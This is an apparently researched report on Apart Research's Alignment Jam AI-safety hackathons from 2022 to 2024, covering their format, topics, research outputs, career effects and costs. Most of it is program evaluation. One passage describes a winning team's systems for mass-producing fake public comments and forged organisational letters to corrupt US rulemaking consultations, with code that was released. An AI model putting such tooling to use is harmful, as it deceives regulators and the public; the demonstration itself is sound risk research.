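# Apart Research's Alignment Jam hackathons, 2022–2024: results and lessons learned

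## What were the Alignment Jams, and how did a weekend work?

The Alignment Jams were weekend research hackathons on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Apart Research, a nonprofit, ran them from autumn 2022 until 2024, when it settled on the name Apart Sprints for the same kind of event. Most hackathons end in a piece of software. An Alignment Jam ended in a short research report, often with code, which a team wrote over a single weekend. Anyone could enter, either from home or at a jam site, a place where a local group hosted participants in person. ("Alignment" is the field's word for getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it.)

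Esben Kran founded Apart. He had been lead data scientist at a startup, researched brain-computer interfaces, and built AI Safety Ideas, a website that collects research questions for people to work on. By around the start of 2024 he was running Apart with a co-director, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who had taken part in the November 2022 jam.

In a mid-2023 funding proposal, Apart Research said it ran the jams because the field had too few researchers, and companies and public institutions would increasingly need skilled people to keep AI systems safe. It did not estimate the size of the shortage. A weekend event requires little time from someone with a job in another field. Apart was still making that argument in November 2025, when it contrasted its hackathons with fellowships that require people to relocate or take a career break.

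The organisers were less sure at the start that the format would work. In the announcement of the first event, *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon* (2022), they presented the weekend as a test of whether hackathons could produce real research results, make participants more confident about doing research, and scale up as a way into the field.

Three subjects came up repeatedly: mechanistic interpretability, evaluations and AI governance. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute, which Alignment Jam (2023) described as "reverse-engineering neural networks". This is needed because a network learns its settings from data, so even its developers cannot directly see how it reaches an answer. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether a model working alone can set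 up a program that watches a chip seller's website and sends a notice when stock arrives. AI governance concerns the laws, standards and institutions through which people steer AI's development and use. A team at a governance jam wrote a policy proposal, without needing to program anything.

### One weekend in November 2022

The interpretability jam of 11–13 November 2022 was the second event and the first with several sites. Local groups hosted participants in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta, and everyone else worked online.

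To enter, people made an account on itch.io, a website for independent video games that also hosts game-making contests, and clicked a button to join. Alignment Jam (2022) asked them on the event's page to cancel if they could not come. Apart welcomed people who could not code and told participants they could arrive late or leave early. Participants in the first event put in 17 hours on average, though a few spent only a couple of hours on their projects.

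Before the weekend, Apart prepared starter code, introductory reading and a list of project ideas. The starter code let teams begin with a working program and spend their time on a research question. The ideas were small enough to attempt in two days, such as reconstructing a network's input from its internal activity or finding a new way to visualise what a language model has learned.

The jam opened on Friday at 6 p.m. Central European Time. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave a 90-minute talk on using the EasyTransformer software library to study Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Participants then split into teams of one to six. Work began at 7:30, with a free dinner.

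Apart advertised 48 hours of research, which is the time from the opening talk to the award ceremony. Submissions closed on Sunday at 2:15 p.m., 44 hours and 15 minutes after the talk began, so a team that started work right after the talk had a little under 43 hours, including sleep.

Apart and the local hosts both helped during the weekend. In the Budapest site's plan for the March 2023 governance jam, for example, Apart offered online office hours on Saturday afternoon and a live review of half-finished projects that evening. The hosts found the room, placed solo participants in groups, checked on the teams and served three meals a day.

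In November, 25 teams handed in a report. The participants then turned into reviewers. Each received five projects to rate before they could choose others to look at, a rule that kept people from rating only their favourites. They scored every project on five criteria:

- ML safety, which counted double: what does the result tell us about the long-term alignment of neural networks?
- Interpretability: has the team found a new method or a striking result?
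- Novelty: is the finding new and surprising?
- Generality: did the team test its claim on more than one or two examples?
- Reproducibility: could someone else easily rerun the work?

The event had about 70 participants, and they completed 217 reviews in the three and a quarter hours allowed, or roughly nine per entry. Apart reported these as 1,085 ratings because it counted each review's five scores separately. One entry received no reviews.

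Nanda and Kran chose the four winners and gave out $2,200 in prizes. Their choices differed from the participants' ratings. The entry that participants rated highest on safety, and joint highest on interpretability and generality, was not among the winners, and the judges' first choice had tied for fourth on safety. The winners presented their work at a ceremony on Sunday evening.

A few teams continued their projects after the weekend. Apart could invite them to join Apart Lab, a part-time remote fellowship lasting three to six months. According to another Apart Research funding proposal, from about the turn of 2024, fellows led their own projects and became first authors on the papers, while Apart provided research guidance, project management and deadlines.

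Later jams followed the same order but allowed more time. In January 2023 the submission page stayed open for 59 hours, until early on Monday morning. From March 2023 the ceremony could be held as late as Wednesday, which gave the judges a few days to read the reports instead of an afternoon. Judging also varied. At the AI testing jam in December 2022, the two judges, Kran and the opening speaker Haydn Belfield, ranked the entries separately and agreed on the top four and the honourable mention, according to Belfield's comment on Apart Research's results post. The organisers left one entry out of the results as an "info hazard", meaning that its contents might help someone do harm.

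### Topics and dates

Apart chose a new topic for each jam, often with a partner organisation that wanted work on it. The main public events were these:

- 30 September 2022, language models. Kran counted 15 participants and seven projects in *Results from the language model hackathon* (2022). Teams studied OpenAI's GPT-3 from the outside, much as a psychologist studies a person, by varying the questions and recording the answers. There was one physical site.
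- 11–13 November 2022, interpretability.
- 16–18 December 2022, AI testing. Thirty-four people submitted 11 projects, online and from sites in Paris, Mexico City, Aarhus, Oxford and the Netherlands.
- 20–23 January 2023, mechanistic interpretability, with 15 entries, six of them from online teams.
- 10–13 February 2023, scalable oversight: how can people supervise AI systems that produce far more than anyone can check?
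- 24–26 March 2023, AI governance. This was the first non-technical jam apart from one at a retreat in Berkeley, and Apart announced a dozen sites.
- 14–16 April 2023, interpretability again, with Nanda as speaker for the third time.
- Midsummer 2023, safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. The exact date is uncertain. In Apart Research's *Apart Newsletter #28*, from that spring, the organisers planned a jam on "safety verification and benchmarks" for 26 May. But a Danish host who posted as theo advertised the benchmarks jam as an alternative to the Roskilde Festival, which falls around the end of June.
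- About 1 October 2023, multi-agent safety: what goes wrong when several AI systems interact? Apart ran this jam with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was preparing a large report on the subject. Lausanne AI Alignment's *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL* advertised co-authorship of that report for teams whose demonstrations made it in.
- November 2023, evaluations. The winning team recorded its meetings and released them as a podcast, beginning with the episode *HACKATHON*.
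- February 2024, multi-agent security. Kran announced this on 5 February as a separate event from the autumn one, and the organisers offered $1,200 in prizes in *Multi-Agent Security Hackathon*.
- 22–24 March 2024, evaluation tasks, with METR, a research group that tests whether AI systems could become dangerous when acting on their own.
- 3–5 May 2024, AI and democracy. In Kran's *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* (2024) the invitation was to build working demonstrations of threats to democratic institutions, such as AI agents that skew opinion polls, and to project those threats into the late 2020s.

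The METR weekend, which Apart called the Code Red Hackathon, differed most from the November 2022 pattern. Participants built tests for METR to run on AI models, and METR paid for each piece of work that met its standard, so any number of participants could earn money, whereas a prize jam rewards only the best few entries. Kran's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon* (2024) lists the rates: $20 for a good idea, $200 for a good specification, and for a finished task three times what a professional would earn by doing it, plus a bonus. A task that would take a software engineer ten hours could pay up to $4,500. Each finished task also had to pass a trial run by a person with exactly the materials the AI model would get.

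### How many events and participants?

All the totals come from Apart Research, mostly from its funding requests. In its mid-2023 proposal, it counted 13 hackathons, over 900 participants and 168 projects. It also mentioned "over 69 events in more than 30 locations", which makes sense only if each local site counts as an event. Around the turn of 2024, it reported 19 sprints, 1,248 participants and 209 projects.

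Both counts start in November 2022 and leave out the language model hackathon held six weeks earlier, in September. Adding the 17 sprints Apart reported for 2023 to the two held in November and December 2022 gives 19, which confirms the omission. Including the September event's 15 participants and seven projects would barely change the totals. But the organisers had used the name Alignment Jam for that event, and they seem to have included it when they numbered the series, since a participant in January 2023 labelled an entry as work for jam number four.

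The numbering of the jams also seems inconsistent. The entry *Benchmarks for safety* belongs to the "9th Alignment Jam", yet Apart already counted 13 hackathons in a proposal that still listed safety benchmarking as an upcoming event. Apart may have been planning a second jam on the topic, but more likely the 13 include events outside the public series. One such event was a governance hackathon that Renan Araujo, a donor to the project, ran in April 2023 for about 30 people at Condor Camp, a talent programme for Brazilian university students.

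Apart also didn't define "participant", which matters because 147 people signed up in November 2022 but only about 70 submitted anything. The project counts are more reliable, and by that measure growth seems to have been uneven. If Apart counted the same way both times, the last six sprints of 2023 added 41 projects, about seven each, compared with 13 each before that. The jam with the Cooperative AI Foundation accounted for 21 of the 41.

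Apart Research has since reported much larger figures, which cover all its events, including those held after the name change. In November 2025 it reported 45 hackathons, over 5,000 participants and 485 research reports. One event that month, with the training organisation BlueDot Impact, had more than 1,000 participants. Around January 2026 Apart advertised 55 events and over 6,000 participants. The two totals may count different things, since ten more events in about two months would be remarkably fast.

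### From Alignment Jam to Apart Sprint

The name changed gradually. Participants in the November 2023 evaluations event still called the events Alignment Jams. Apart Research's proposal from around the turn of 2024 used both names in the heading "Research Sprints (Alignment Jams)". In April 2024, Kran invited people to the May democracy event as a "research hackathon", but the results appeared in June as those of a "Research Sprint".

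By July 2024 the new name had replaced the old one. Kran edited Apart Research's page on the discussion forum LessWrong, and the description from that month uses the name "the Apart Sprints" for the events Apart hosts. The stated subject has also changed, and Apart Research now presents the sprints on its GitHub page as events "for AI security and governance", without mentioning alignment. LessWrong kept a separate tag for posts from the Alignment Jams, and users confused the two tags often enough that someone proposed merging them.

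## What research came out of the jams, and how good was it?

Only a handful of the 209 reports that teams submitted by the end of 2023 became academic papers. The best-documented projects are three interpretability prizewinners, two from the November 2022 jam and one from the January 2023 jam. Other researchers commented on all three in detail, and later work has tested or built on them.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

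A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It contains thousands of neurons, simple units that each produce a number, called an activation, at every token. To learn what a neuron does, researchers often collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This is slow because the passages are long and most of their text is unrelated to the neuron.

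Alex Foote, a data scientist who entered the November jam alone, automated part of the search. Foote's program cut each passage down to the shortest piece that activated the neuron about as strongly as the full passage did. It then used BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to swap the remaining words for likely alternatives, and measured the activation again. One neuron had an activation of 2.90 on a snippet of formatting code for a figure in a scientific article. When the program replaced the figure's identifier with "thumb", the activation fell to 0.02.

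Neel Nanda, one of the two judges, called the project "really awesome" but pointed out a mistake. Foote was studying a model that reads left to right, so a neuron's activation at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens. Trimming or changing the text after the token of interest can't affect the neuron's activation on that token. This fits Foote's own example, in which four versions of the code that differed only near the end all scored 2.90.

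Nanda then joined the project as a co-author. In April 2023, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, presented a corrected method, short for "Neuron to Graph". It works in four steps:

- Find the token with the highest activation and discard the text after it. Then add back the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value.
- Hide each remaining token in turn. A token's importance is 1 − (activation with the token hidden ÷ normal activation), so a token that the neuron can't do without scores close to 1.
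- Use BERT to generate variations on the important tokens.
- Combine the results into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the context each one needs.

Researchers can also check an interpretation by using the graph to predict where the neuron will fire in new text. Foote and colleagues tried this on 50 random neurons from each layer of a small six-layer model. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if a graph predicts most of the actual firings and few false ones. The average score was 0.74 in the first layer and 0.42 in the last. According to Apart Research, the project led to a publication in the workshop programme of ICLR 2023, a major machine learning conference.

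A longer paper in May, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), built graphs for all 18,432 neurons in the model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. F1 now ranged from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. The graphs beat a simple list of the tokens that had activated each neuron before, which scored 0.53 and 0.27 in those layers. The graphs worked worst in the later layers, where neurons tend to respond to abstract ideas instead of particular words. The test passages came from the 20 that activated each neuron most, so the scores don't show how well the graphs would do on ordinary text.

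Other researchers have used the method mostly because it takes little computation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used an improved version to test sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a larger number of simpler signals. Having GPT-4 simulate each signal would have taken far more computation. But the paper warns that N2G can capture only very simple patterns. N2G was still in use in March 2026, when *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* applied it to signals from the reasoning steps of a language model.

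### Moving the Louvre to Rome

Language models sometimes learn things that are false or out of date, and retraining them is expensive. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) instead changes the weights in one layer so that the model completes a particular fact differently, for example by placing the Louvre in Rome.

A good edit should leave other facts unchanged, a property researchers call specificity. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, tested this with questions about related subjects. For example, after editing a model to place the Louvre outside Paris, one might ask it where other Paris landmarks are.

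At the November jam, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates found a problem that these questions missed. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model would bring Rome into unrelated sentences. For example, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team called this a "loud fact". They also found that the model didn't draw obvious conclusions from an edit. It put the Louvre in Rome but not in Italy. Nanda thought they had found a real flaw in the ROME team's test, though he added that other papers used worse tests.

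The team had only proposed a stricter test by the end of the weekend. They later built it and published the results in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The new test, COUNTERFACT+, adds the edited statement before each test question in COUNTERFACT, an existing benchmark that contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model.

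The table gives their results for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the share of questions on which the model assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the answer introduced by the edit. MEMIT is a later version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. Fine-tuning here means ordinary further training with a limit on how much one layer can change.

| Editing method | COUNTERFACT | COUNTERFACT+ |
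|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Even the unedited model did worse on the new benchmark, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just read. That could explain only a little under half of ROME's drop. MEMIT was the best of the three methods on the old benchmark, but fine-tuning was best on the new one.

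To detect side effects on words other than the two answers, such as an edited model becoming more likely to write "Vatican", Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of P(w) × log(P(w) ÷ P\*(w)) over every possible next token w, where P is the token's probability before the edit and P\* its probability afterwards. It is zero if the edit leaves every probability unchanged. For ROME on GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as high on COUNTERFACT+ as on COUNTERFACT, and for fine-tuning it was about 1.6 times as high.

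Fine-tuning does worse than ROME and MEMIT when someone rephrases the edited fact, so these results don't make it the better method overall. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested only one edit at a time and didn't test conversations. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) later cited the work as evidence that a model's factual knowledge is hard to change, but this isn't independent support because Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers.

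### A neuron that predicts "an"

At the January 2023 jam, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo investigated how GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between "a" and "an". The model produces one token at a time, so it has to choose before it has written the noun.

They had trouble finding a sentence in which the model would predict "an", and gave up on the smallest version of GPT-2. With the large version, they used a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree, then climbing an apple tree and picking something. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, the model rated "a" as more likely.

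Miller and Neo then used activation patching. They saved the model's internal activity on the apple sentence, ran the lemon sentence, and restored one piece of the saved activity at a time. If restoring a piece moves the model back towards "an", that piece matters for the choice. Restoring one neuron, number 892 in layer 31, recovered 50% of the original difference between the two words' scores. Restoring all the neurons in that layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons contributed nothing overall.

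This test used only one pair of sentences, so they also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was "an". The neuron's outgoing connections also matched the model's internal representation of "an" more closely than any other neuron's did. When it fires, it seems simply to make the model more likely to predict "an" as the next word.

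A reader asked whether Miller and Neo had tried many similar tasks and reported the one that worked. They replied that it was the first thing they had looked at. Nanda was surprised that patching single neurons worked so well, and found this much more convincing than their other evidence. Their next attempt was less tidy, because a neuron that matched "though" also predicted "however". They got cleaner results when they looked only for pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match. In the top five such pairs, the neuron's activity closely tracked the model's predictions.

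Neo and colleagues went on to study these "next-token neurons" more generally, looking for the attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another) that switch them on. One head activated a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". They had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then predict its activity on new text from the description. In GPT-2 Large, the descriptions scored an average of about 0.575 out of 1, only slightly better than a random baseline. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reported more neurons like the "an" neuron, including a large family in late layers that promote or suppress groups of related tokens, such as single-digit numbers.

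Miller and Neo wrote that they still didn't have a full answer to their original question, because they hadn't explained how the model knows that "apple" is coming. Two papers from 2026 go much further:

- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied the Qwen-3 family of models. Before the largest one they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, writes "an accountant", it already has internal features that stand for "accountant". Switching off such features made it less likely to choose "an" correctly. The smallest models always chose "a".
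- Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found that three smaller models also forecast the noun, at least in sentences where they were already predicting correctly. Changing the part of the forecast that represents the noun's first sound flipped the article in up to 84–90% of cases.

Neither paper cites Miller and Neo, who seem to have picked a good question early without having much influence on how others answered it. OpenAI's blog may have cited their work, though. Erin Robertson, who hosted three jams at the London EA Hub, wrote in a comment on Apart Research's 2023 funding proposal that the blog had cited one team's work. She didn't say which team, but Miller and Neo had worked at the hub.

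### Weaker and disputed entries

Some projects were much less successful, including a few that won prizes. One of the four winning teams in November 2022, a group of six, trained a neural network to play Connect Four. Mathematicians have solved the game and there are simple rules for perfect play, so the team looked for signs of those rules inside the network. They reported finding them and using them to play better against it. Nanda praised the idea but wrote, "It doesn't seem like you made much progress". He suspected that their technique, which searches a network's activity for concepts that people understand, was hard to apply. The judges appear to have rewarded an original idea more than a result.

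Another disputed entry was "This is Fine(-tuning)", a benchmark for how well a language model resists bad training data, which received an honourable mention in December 2022. The team planned to train a model on wrong answers and record how quickly its performance fell, with a slower fall counting as better. A commenter on Apart Research's results post objected that this mainly measures how slowly a model learns. A model that answered "42" to every question would get the top score, because no amount of bad data could change its answers. The commenter suggested training on both good and bad data and comparing how much the model learned from each. A model that can't learn would then no longer score well. The judges had raised a different concern, that each new task might need its own benchmark.

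Some solid projects with overstated numbers fell between these and the three successes. In January 2023, Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer looked for the parts of GPT-2 Small that choose between "he" and "she". They isolated 5% of the model's components, counting each component separately at each word, and this subset did the job 65% as well as the full model. Nanda thought the 5% figure was "a bit inflated", because most words in a sentence don't matter for this task and their components are easy to discard. He also said the project was very much the kind of work he had hoped the jam would produce.

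### Governance and multi-agent projects

At the AI and democracy event in May 2024, one of the four winning teams tested how easily AI could corrupt the public consultations that US federal agencies hold on proposed rules. Sam Patterson and three teammates built one system that wrote large numbers of realistic comments and another that forged letters from influential organisations, with logos. They surveyed 38 people, who were often unsure which comments were real. Kran thought the team had enough data for a paper, but such a small survey could have missed a modest ability to spot the fakes.

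The autumn 2023 multi-agent jam with the Cooperative AI Foundation was unusually productive. According to Apart Research's proposal from around the turn of 2024, its 21 submissions led to two workshop papers at NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, and two contributions to the foundation's report. If those were four different projects, about one in five submissions led to a workshop paper or a report contribution. One likely reason is that the foundation already needed material for its report. In a comment that Apart quoted, the foundation's research director, Lewis Hammond, praised the organisation and turnout but didn't assess the research.

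### How many submissions became papers?

In the same proposal, Apart Research counted six papers by Apart Lab fellows in 2023, which is about 3% of the 209 submissions. But it also reported three accepted papers and five under review. Counting only the accepted papers gives 1.4%, and counting all eight gives 3.8%.

None of these figures is a true success rate. Some of the papers may not have started at a jam, and one submission can produce two papers, as Foote's did. Teams from the last events of 2023 had little time to publish. The figures also omit some work from the jams. The three accepted papers were at NeurIPS, ACL and ICLR, so that count must omit at least one of the two NeurIPS papers from the multi-agent jam. It also excludes blog posts, which is how Miller and Neo published their neuron finding.

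The papers are also fairly weak evidence of the quality of the weekend's work. Foote's first paper took about five months, corrected a basic mistake and had four co-authors, including Nanda. Apart quoted an anonymous Lab fellow who said the fellowship bridged the gap between "a rough hackathon submission and a well-refined conference paper".

Renan Araujo, the donor who ran the Condor Camp hackathon, wondered whether Apart emphasized publishing too much. Araujo thought the governance questions were good, but was less sure about the quality of what teams produced and wanted someone with a technical background to evaluate it. Araujo also saw benefits in publishing, since conferences and journals give teams outside feedback and the chance of a publication motivates participants. Araujo thought the jams mattered mainly as a way to find talented people.

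Kran replied that the judges had generally been "pleasantly surprised" by the quality, given how little time the teams had. He argued that publication is an underrated way to train researchers, since it gives them deadlines and something definite to finish. It also produces public code, talks and posters that others can use.

Kran's case for publishing as training is reasonable, and the Foote and ROME projects both improved a great deal before publication. But this doesn't settle Araujo's question about quality. Kran was passing on the judges' opinions, and work can be impressive for a weekend without being useful to the field. Nanda's comments are better evidence because he gave specific criticisms, but he was mostly writing about winners. No one seems to have assessed a random sample of the submissions.

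### Projects that might be dangerous

Apart hosted submissions on its own website, but said in its mid-2023 proposal that it marked and retracted unsafe ones, then discussed next steps with the teams. It reported "2 major cases" so far but did not describe them. That makes sense if the details were dangerous, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the decisions. One case may have been the entry that the organisers left out of the December 2022 results.

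Around the turn of 2024, Apart still listed hazardous publications among the main ways its work could go wrong. It planned to define its publication policy more clearly and have people inside and outside the organisation review risky work. It did share some projects with harmful uses. After the democracy event, it linked to the code for the fake public comments and to another winning team's tool that could both write and rebut disinformation.

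## Did the jams bring people into AI safety work, and at what cost?

If Araujo was right that the jams mattered mainly as a way to find talented people, the important number is how many participants went on to work in AI safety who otherwise wouldn't have. Nobody measured that, though Apart surveyed participants after events and later collected stories about individual careers, and a host in Paris made his own count.

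### What participants reported after a jam

After the first event, in September 2022, participants reported an average rise of 12.5% in their chance of working on alignment. November's participants put their chance of working on interpretability at 60%, up from 52.5%, and in December the average rise was 10 points. Apart later pooled its surveys, and its mid-2023 funding proposal, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, reported a 9.15% rise in the chance of an AI safety career.

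The questions differed, so these figures can't show whether the jams became more or less persuasive. For instance, a participant who switched to interpretability from another kind of safety research would have raised the November figure without adding anyone to the field. The pooled figure may also have become outdated. Around the start of 2024, after six more events, Apart Research still put it at 9.15, this time in percentage points.

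Apart also reported a "net promoter score" of 8.7 out of 10 in the first proposal and 8.6 in the second. This was participants' average rating of how likely they were to recommend the event. The standard net promoter score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. It can't be calculated from an average alone, since an average of 8.6 would mean a standard score of 60 if 60% of participants answered 9 and the rest answered 8, but 30 if 30% answered 10 and the rest answered 8.

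The people who answered may not have been typical either. In November 2022, 28 of the roughly 70 people who submitted work filled in the survey, and their average rose by 7.5 points. If the other 42 or so didn't change their plans, the average rise for the whole group was about 3 points (7.5 × 28 ÷ 70), and lower still if the weekend put some of them off. It could also have been 7.5 or more, but people who enjoyed an event are usually more willing to fill in a survey about it.

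The 28 respondents were already keen on interpretability before the jam. They rated their odds of working on it at that point as better than even, though they seem to have estimated those odds from memory afterwards. A survey taken straight after a weekend event can't show whether the enthusiasm lasted, or whether people would have become just as interested without the jam. The same limits apply to Apart's finding that 80% of participants rated the weekend at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

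If the survey answers were accurate, a rise of 9.15 percentage points across the 1,248 participants Apart had counted by then would mean about 114 extra people in AI safety. In November 2025, after more than 5,000 participants, Apart Research reported 30 job placements. The comparison is rough because Apart missed some careers, some people attended several events, and not everyone who works on AI safety has a job at an organisation Apart would count. But the gap is wide enough that the survey answers are better read as a sign of enthusiasm than as a forecast.

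### Careers that followed

The clearest case comes from the Code Red Hackathon with METR in March 2024, shortly before the name changed. In an appeal for donations, Apart Research (2025) described a participant with a background in physics, robotics and startups who joined METR's technical staff "largely because of our event". This was almost certainly Sami Jawhar, whom Apart later named as having joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. The account is Apart's, not METR's, but it is plausible because participants were building tests for METR to use, so METR could judge their work before hiring anyone.

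Araujo described another case first-hand in a comment on Apart Research's 2023 proposal. A former Condor Camp student who wasn't working on AI governance led a team at the April 2023 hackathon and received an honorary prize. The student then used the project to get into a fellowship at CHERI, a Swiss programme for research on catastrophic risks. Araujo said the event had "reactivated" someone the camp had already found, which is a more modest claim than saying it brought in a newcomer.

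Two prizewinners from the early jams also moved into the field. Clement Neo, who helped find the "an" neuron in January 2023, had been a research intern at Oxford and was a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute by 2025. He also worked part-time for Apart. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who had a doctorate in quantum optics and had worked as an AI engineer at several startups, went from the November 2022 jam to running Apart's research. He had also held a fellowship at PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, so he might well have ended up in the field without the jam.

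Apart's November 2025 list contains several more impressive careers, but it doesn't give the dates of the events these people attended:

- Cameron Tice founded Geodesic Research, which studies the safety of AI systems' written reasoning. Tice said his life changed when he applied for an Apart hackathon.
- Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding the company Asymmetric Security, and traced all her work in AI security to Apart.
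- Philip Quirke was an IT professional with no AI experience. He became a research lead at the company Martian, wrote five papers and won $90,000 in grants.
- Luke Marks became a research fellow at Anthropic, and estimated that the Apart fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years.
- Prithvi Shahani used his portfolio of work to get a position at Anthropic.

Any of them could have started after the jams became sprints. Majid and Marks also gave more credit to the fellowship, which offered participants months of help, than to the weekend event.

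Apart's early reports of placements were also a little imprecise. Apart said in an application to ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, that two fellows had secured positions at Oxford and another had become a contractor at ARC Evals (now METR). In the related application from around the turn of 2024, it said the two were only "on track" to get the Oxford positions. A gap of a few weeks between the applications may explain the difference.

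Yashvardhan Sharma, who donated to the 2023 proposal, suggested that Apart track participants' careers. Kran replied that Apart hadn't had the capacity to follow everyone, and that its data were "not comprehensive". Two years later Apart still had little information about people who had taken part at local sites, although it said organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it about several career changes.

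Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who organised Apart hackathons in Paris, wrote in 2025 that each one led, on average, to 0.6 people starting full-time work in AI safety. He had previously run other hackathons and found Apart's format far more effective for the effort involved. His account is better evidence than most of the testimonials because he wasn't on Apart's staff. But he was supporting Apart's fundraising appeal at the time, and he didn't estimate how many of those people would have joined the field anyway.

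His figure also suggests that Apart's own count was too low. In its 2025 appeal, Apart reported 26 placements from 42 sprints, or about 0.6 per event for all sites combined. That is about the same as his rate for Paris alone, and it would be odd for one site to match the total for all of them. Segerie may have counted more generously, or Paris may have been unusually good at keeping people involved, but given what Apart admitted about its local data, it probably missed some careers too.

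### Would they have succeeded anyway?

Around the turn of 2024, a reviewer on Manifund, a website where charitable projects ask for donations, questioned Apart about its effect on participants' careers. If a participant later got a research position at Oxford, how could a donor know that the person wouldn't have found something similarly impressive without Apart? The reviewer also asked whether funding individuals directly would be more efficient. Apart quoted both objections in its reply but didn't name the reviewer.

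Apart replied to the first objection that a peer-reviewed paper, especially as first author, is often critical for getting a research job, and that its fellows were less likely to produce one without its help. Its evidence for the first claim was that fellows had said their job interviews were mostly about their fellowship projects, and one interviewer had called the fellowship a strong part of a candidate's résumé. For the second claim, Apart had only the fellows' own opinions, and it acknowledged that evidence was harder to find.

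Neither piece of evidence is strong. Interviewers naturally ask about a candidate's latest project, so without the fellowship they would have asked about a different one. Fellows can say how much help they received, but not what they would have achieved without it. The argument also hardly applies to the jams, because Apart had 24 fellows in 2023 and more than 1,000 hackathon participants. About 98% of participants therefore attended a weekend event and got no help with a paper.

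Apart's better answer to the question about funding individuals was that meeting large numbers of people at the hackathons let it pick out talented ones whom other funders would have overlooked. A funder can't support someone it has never heard of, and a finished project is more informative than an application form. This supports using hackathons to find people, but a donor could then fund those people directly, and it is unclear whether the fellowship would help them more than a grant.

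Apart could test the fellowship's effect by comparing, after a year or two, the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly turned down, since the two groups would have started with similar ability and interest. To measure the effect of the weekend itself, Apart would at least need to know which participants were new to the field beforehand.

The organiser of a site in Bogotá collected some of that information at an Apart Sprint in 2026, and reported that 179 people applied, 33 came on the first day and 25 submitted a report. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published AI safety work and nine had at most taken a course or read about the subject. Sixteen people answered the main survey afterwards. The organiser then held one-to-one conversations with participants, sent them daily notices of entry-level opportunities and arranged a reunion.

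This is fuller than anything Apart published about a single site during the jam years, and it shows that most of the respondents were newcomers. But it doesn't settle the counterfactual question, because 20 of the 33 didn't answer the first survey and Apart was still choosing whom to support further when the organiser wrote the report.

### What an event cost

Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for Apart to host four hackathons. It dated this support to December 2022 in its description of a later grant, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. The later grant was $161,280 for monthly hackathons. Longterm Wiki dates it to January 2025, which fits with Apart Research (2025) listing Open Philanthropy among the funders of the previous 12 months. The later grant therefore paid for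 sprints held after the jams were renamed.

The table divides these grants, and Apart's own estimates, by the number of events. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many months the later grant covered, so that row assumes a year.

| Source of the figure | Amount | Events | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, December 2022 | $130,050 | 4 | $32,500 |
| Apart's request, mid-2023 | $50,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
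| Open Philanthropy, January 2025 | $161,280 | 12 (assumed) | $13,400 |
| Apart's appeal, mid-2025 | $50,000 | 3 | $16,700 |
| Apart's estimate, November 2025 | $12,500 | 1 | $12,500 |

The mid-2023 request was for $35,000 for a project manager for six months, $10,000 for prizes and $5,000 for everything else, including marketing, software and travel. It included no pay for Kran or for Fazl Barez, Apart's chief technology officer, and another funder was already covering part of Apart's running costs, so those events actually cost more than $10,000 each. The first Open Philanthropy grants may have paid for more of the staff and for setting up the series, which would help explain the much higher figure.

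By mid-2023 the jams had averaged about 69 participants and 13 projects each. If a jam cost $32,500, that is about $470 per participant and $2,500 per project. If it cost $10,000, the figures are about $145 and $770.

These sums leave out the unpaid work of hosts and participants, and often the cost of local sites. The Bogotá site cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, and Apart paid about $3,030 of it. Apart's share for four such sites would use up nearly all of the $12,500 that it gave as the cost of a whole hackathon in November 2025. The Bogotá figure excludes the organiser's time and the prizes, judging and website that Apart provided centrally. Partner organisations sometimes paid Apart separately, from $1,000 to $20,000.

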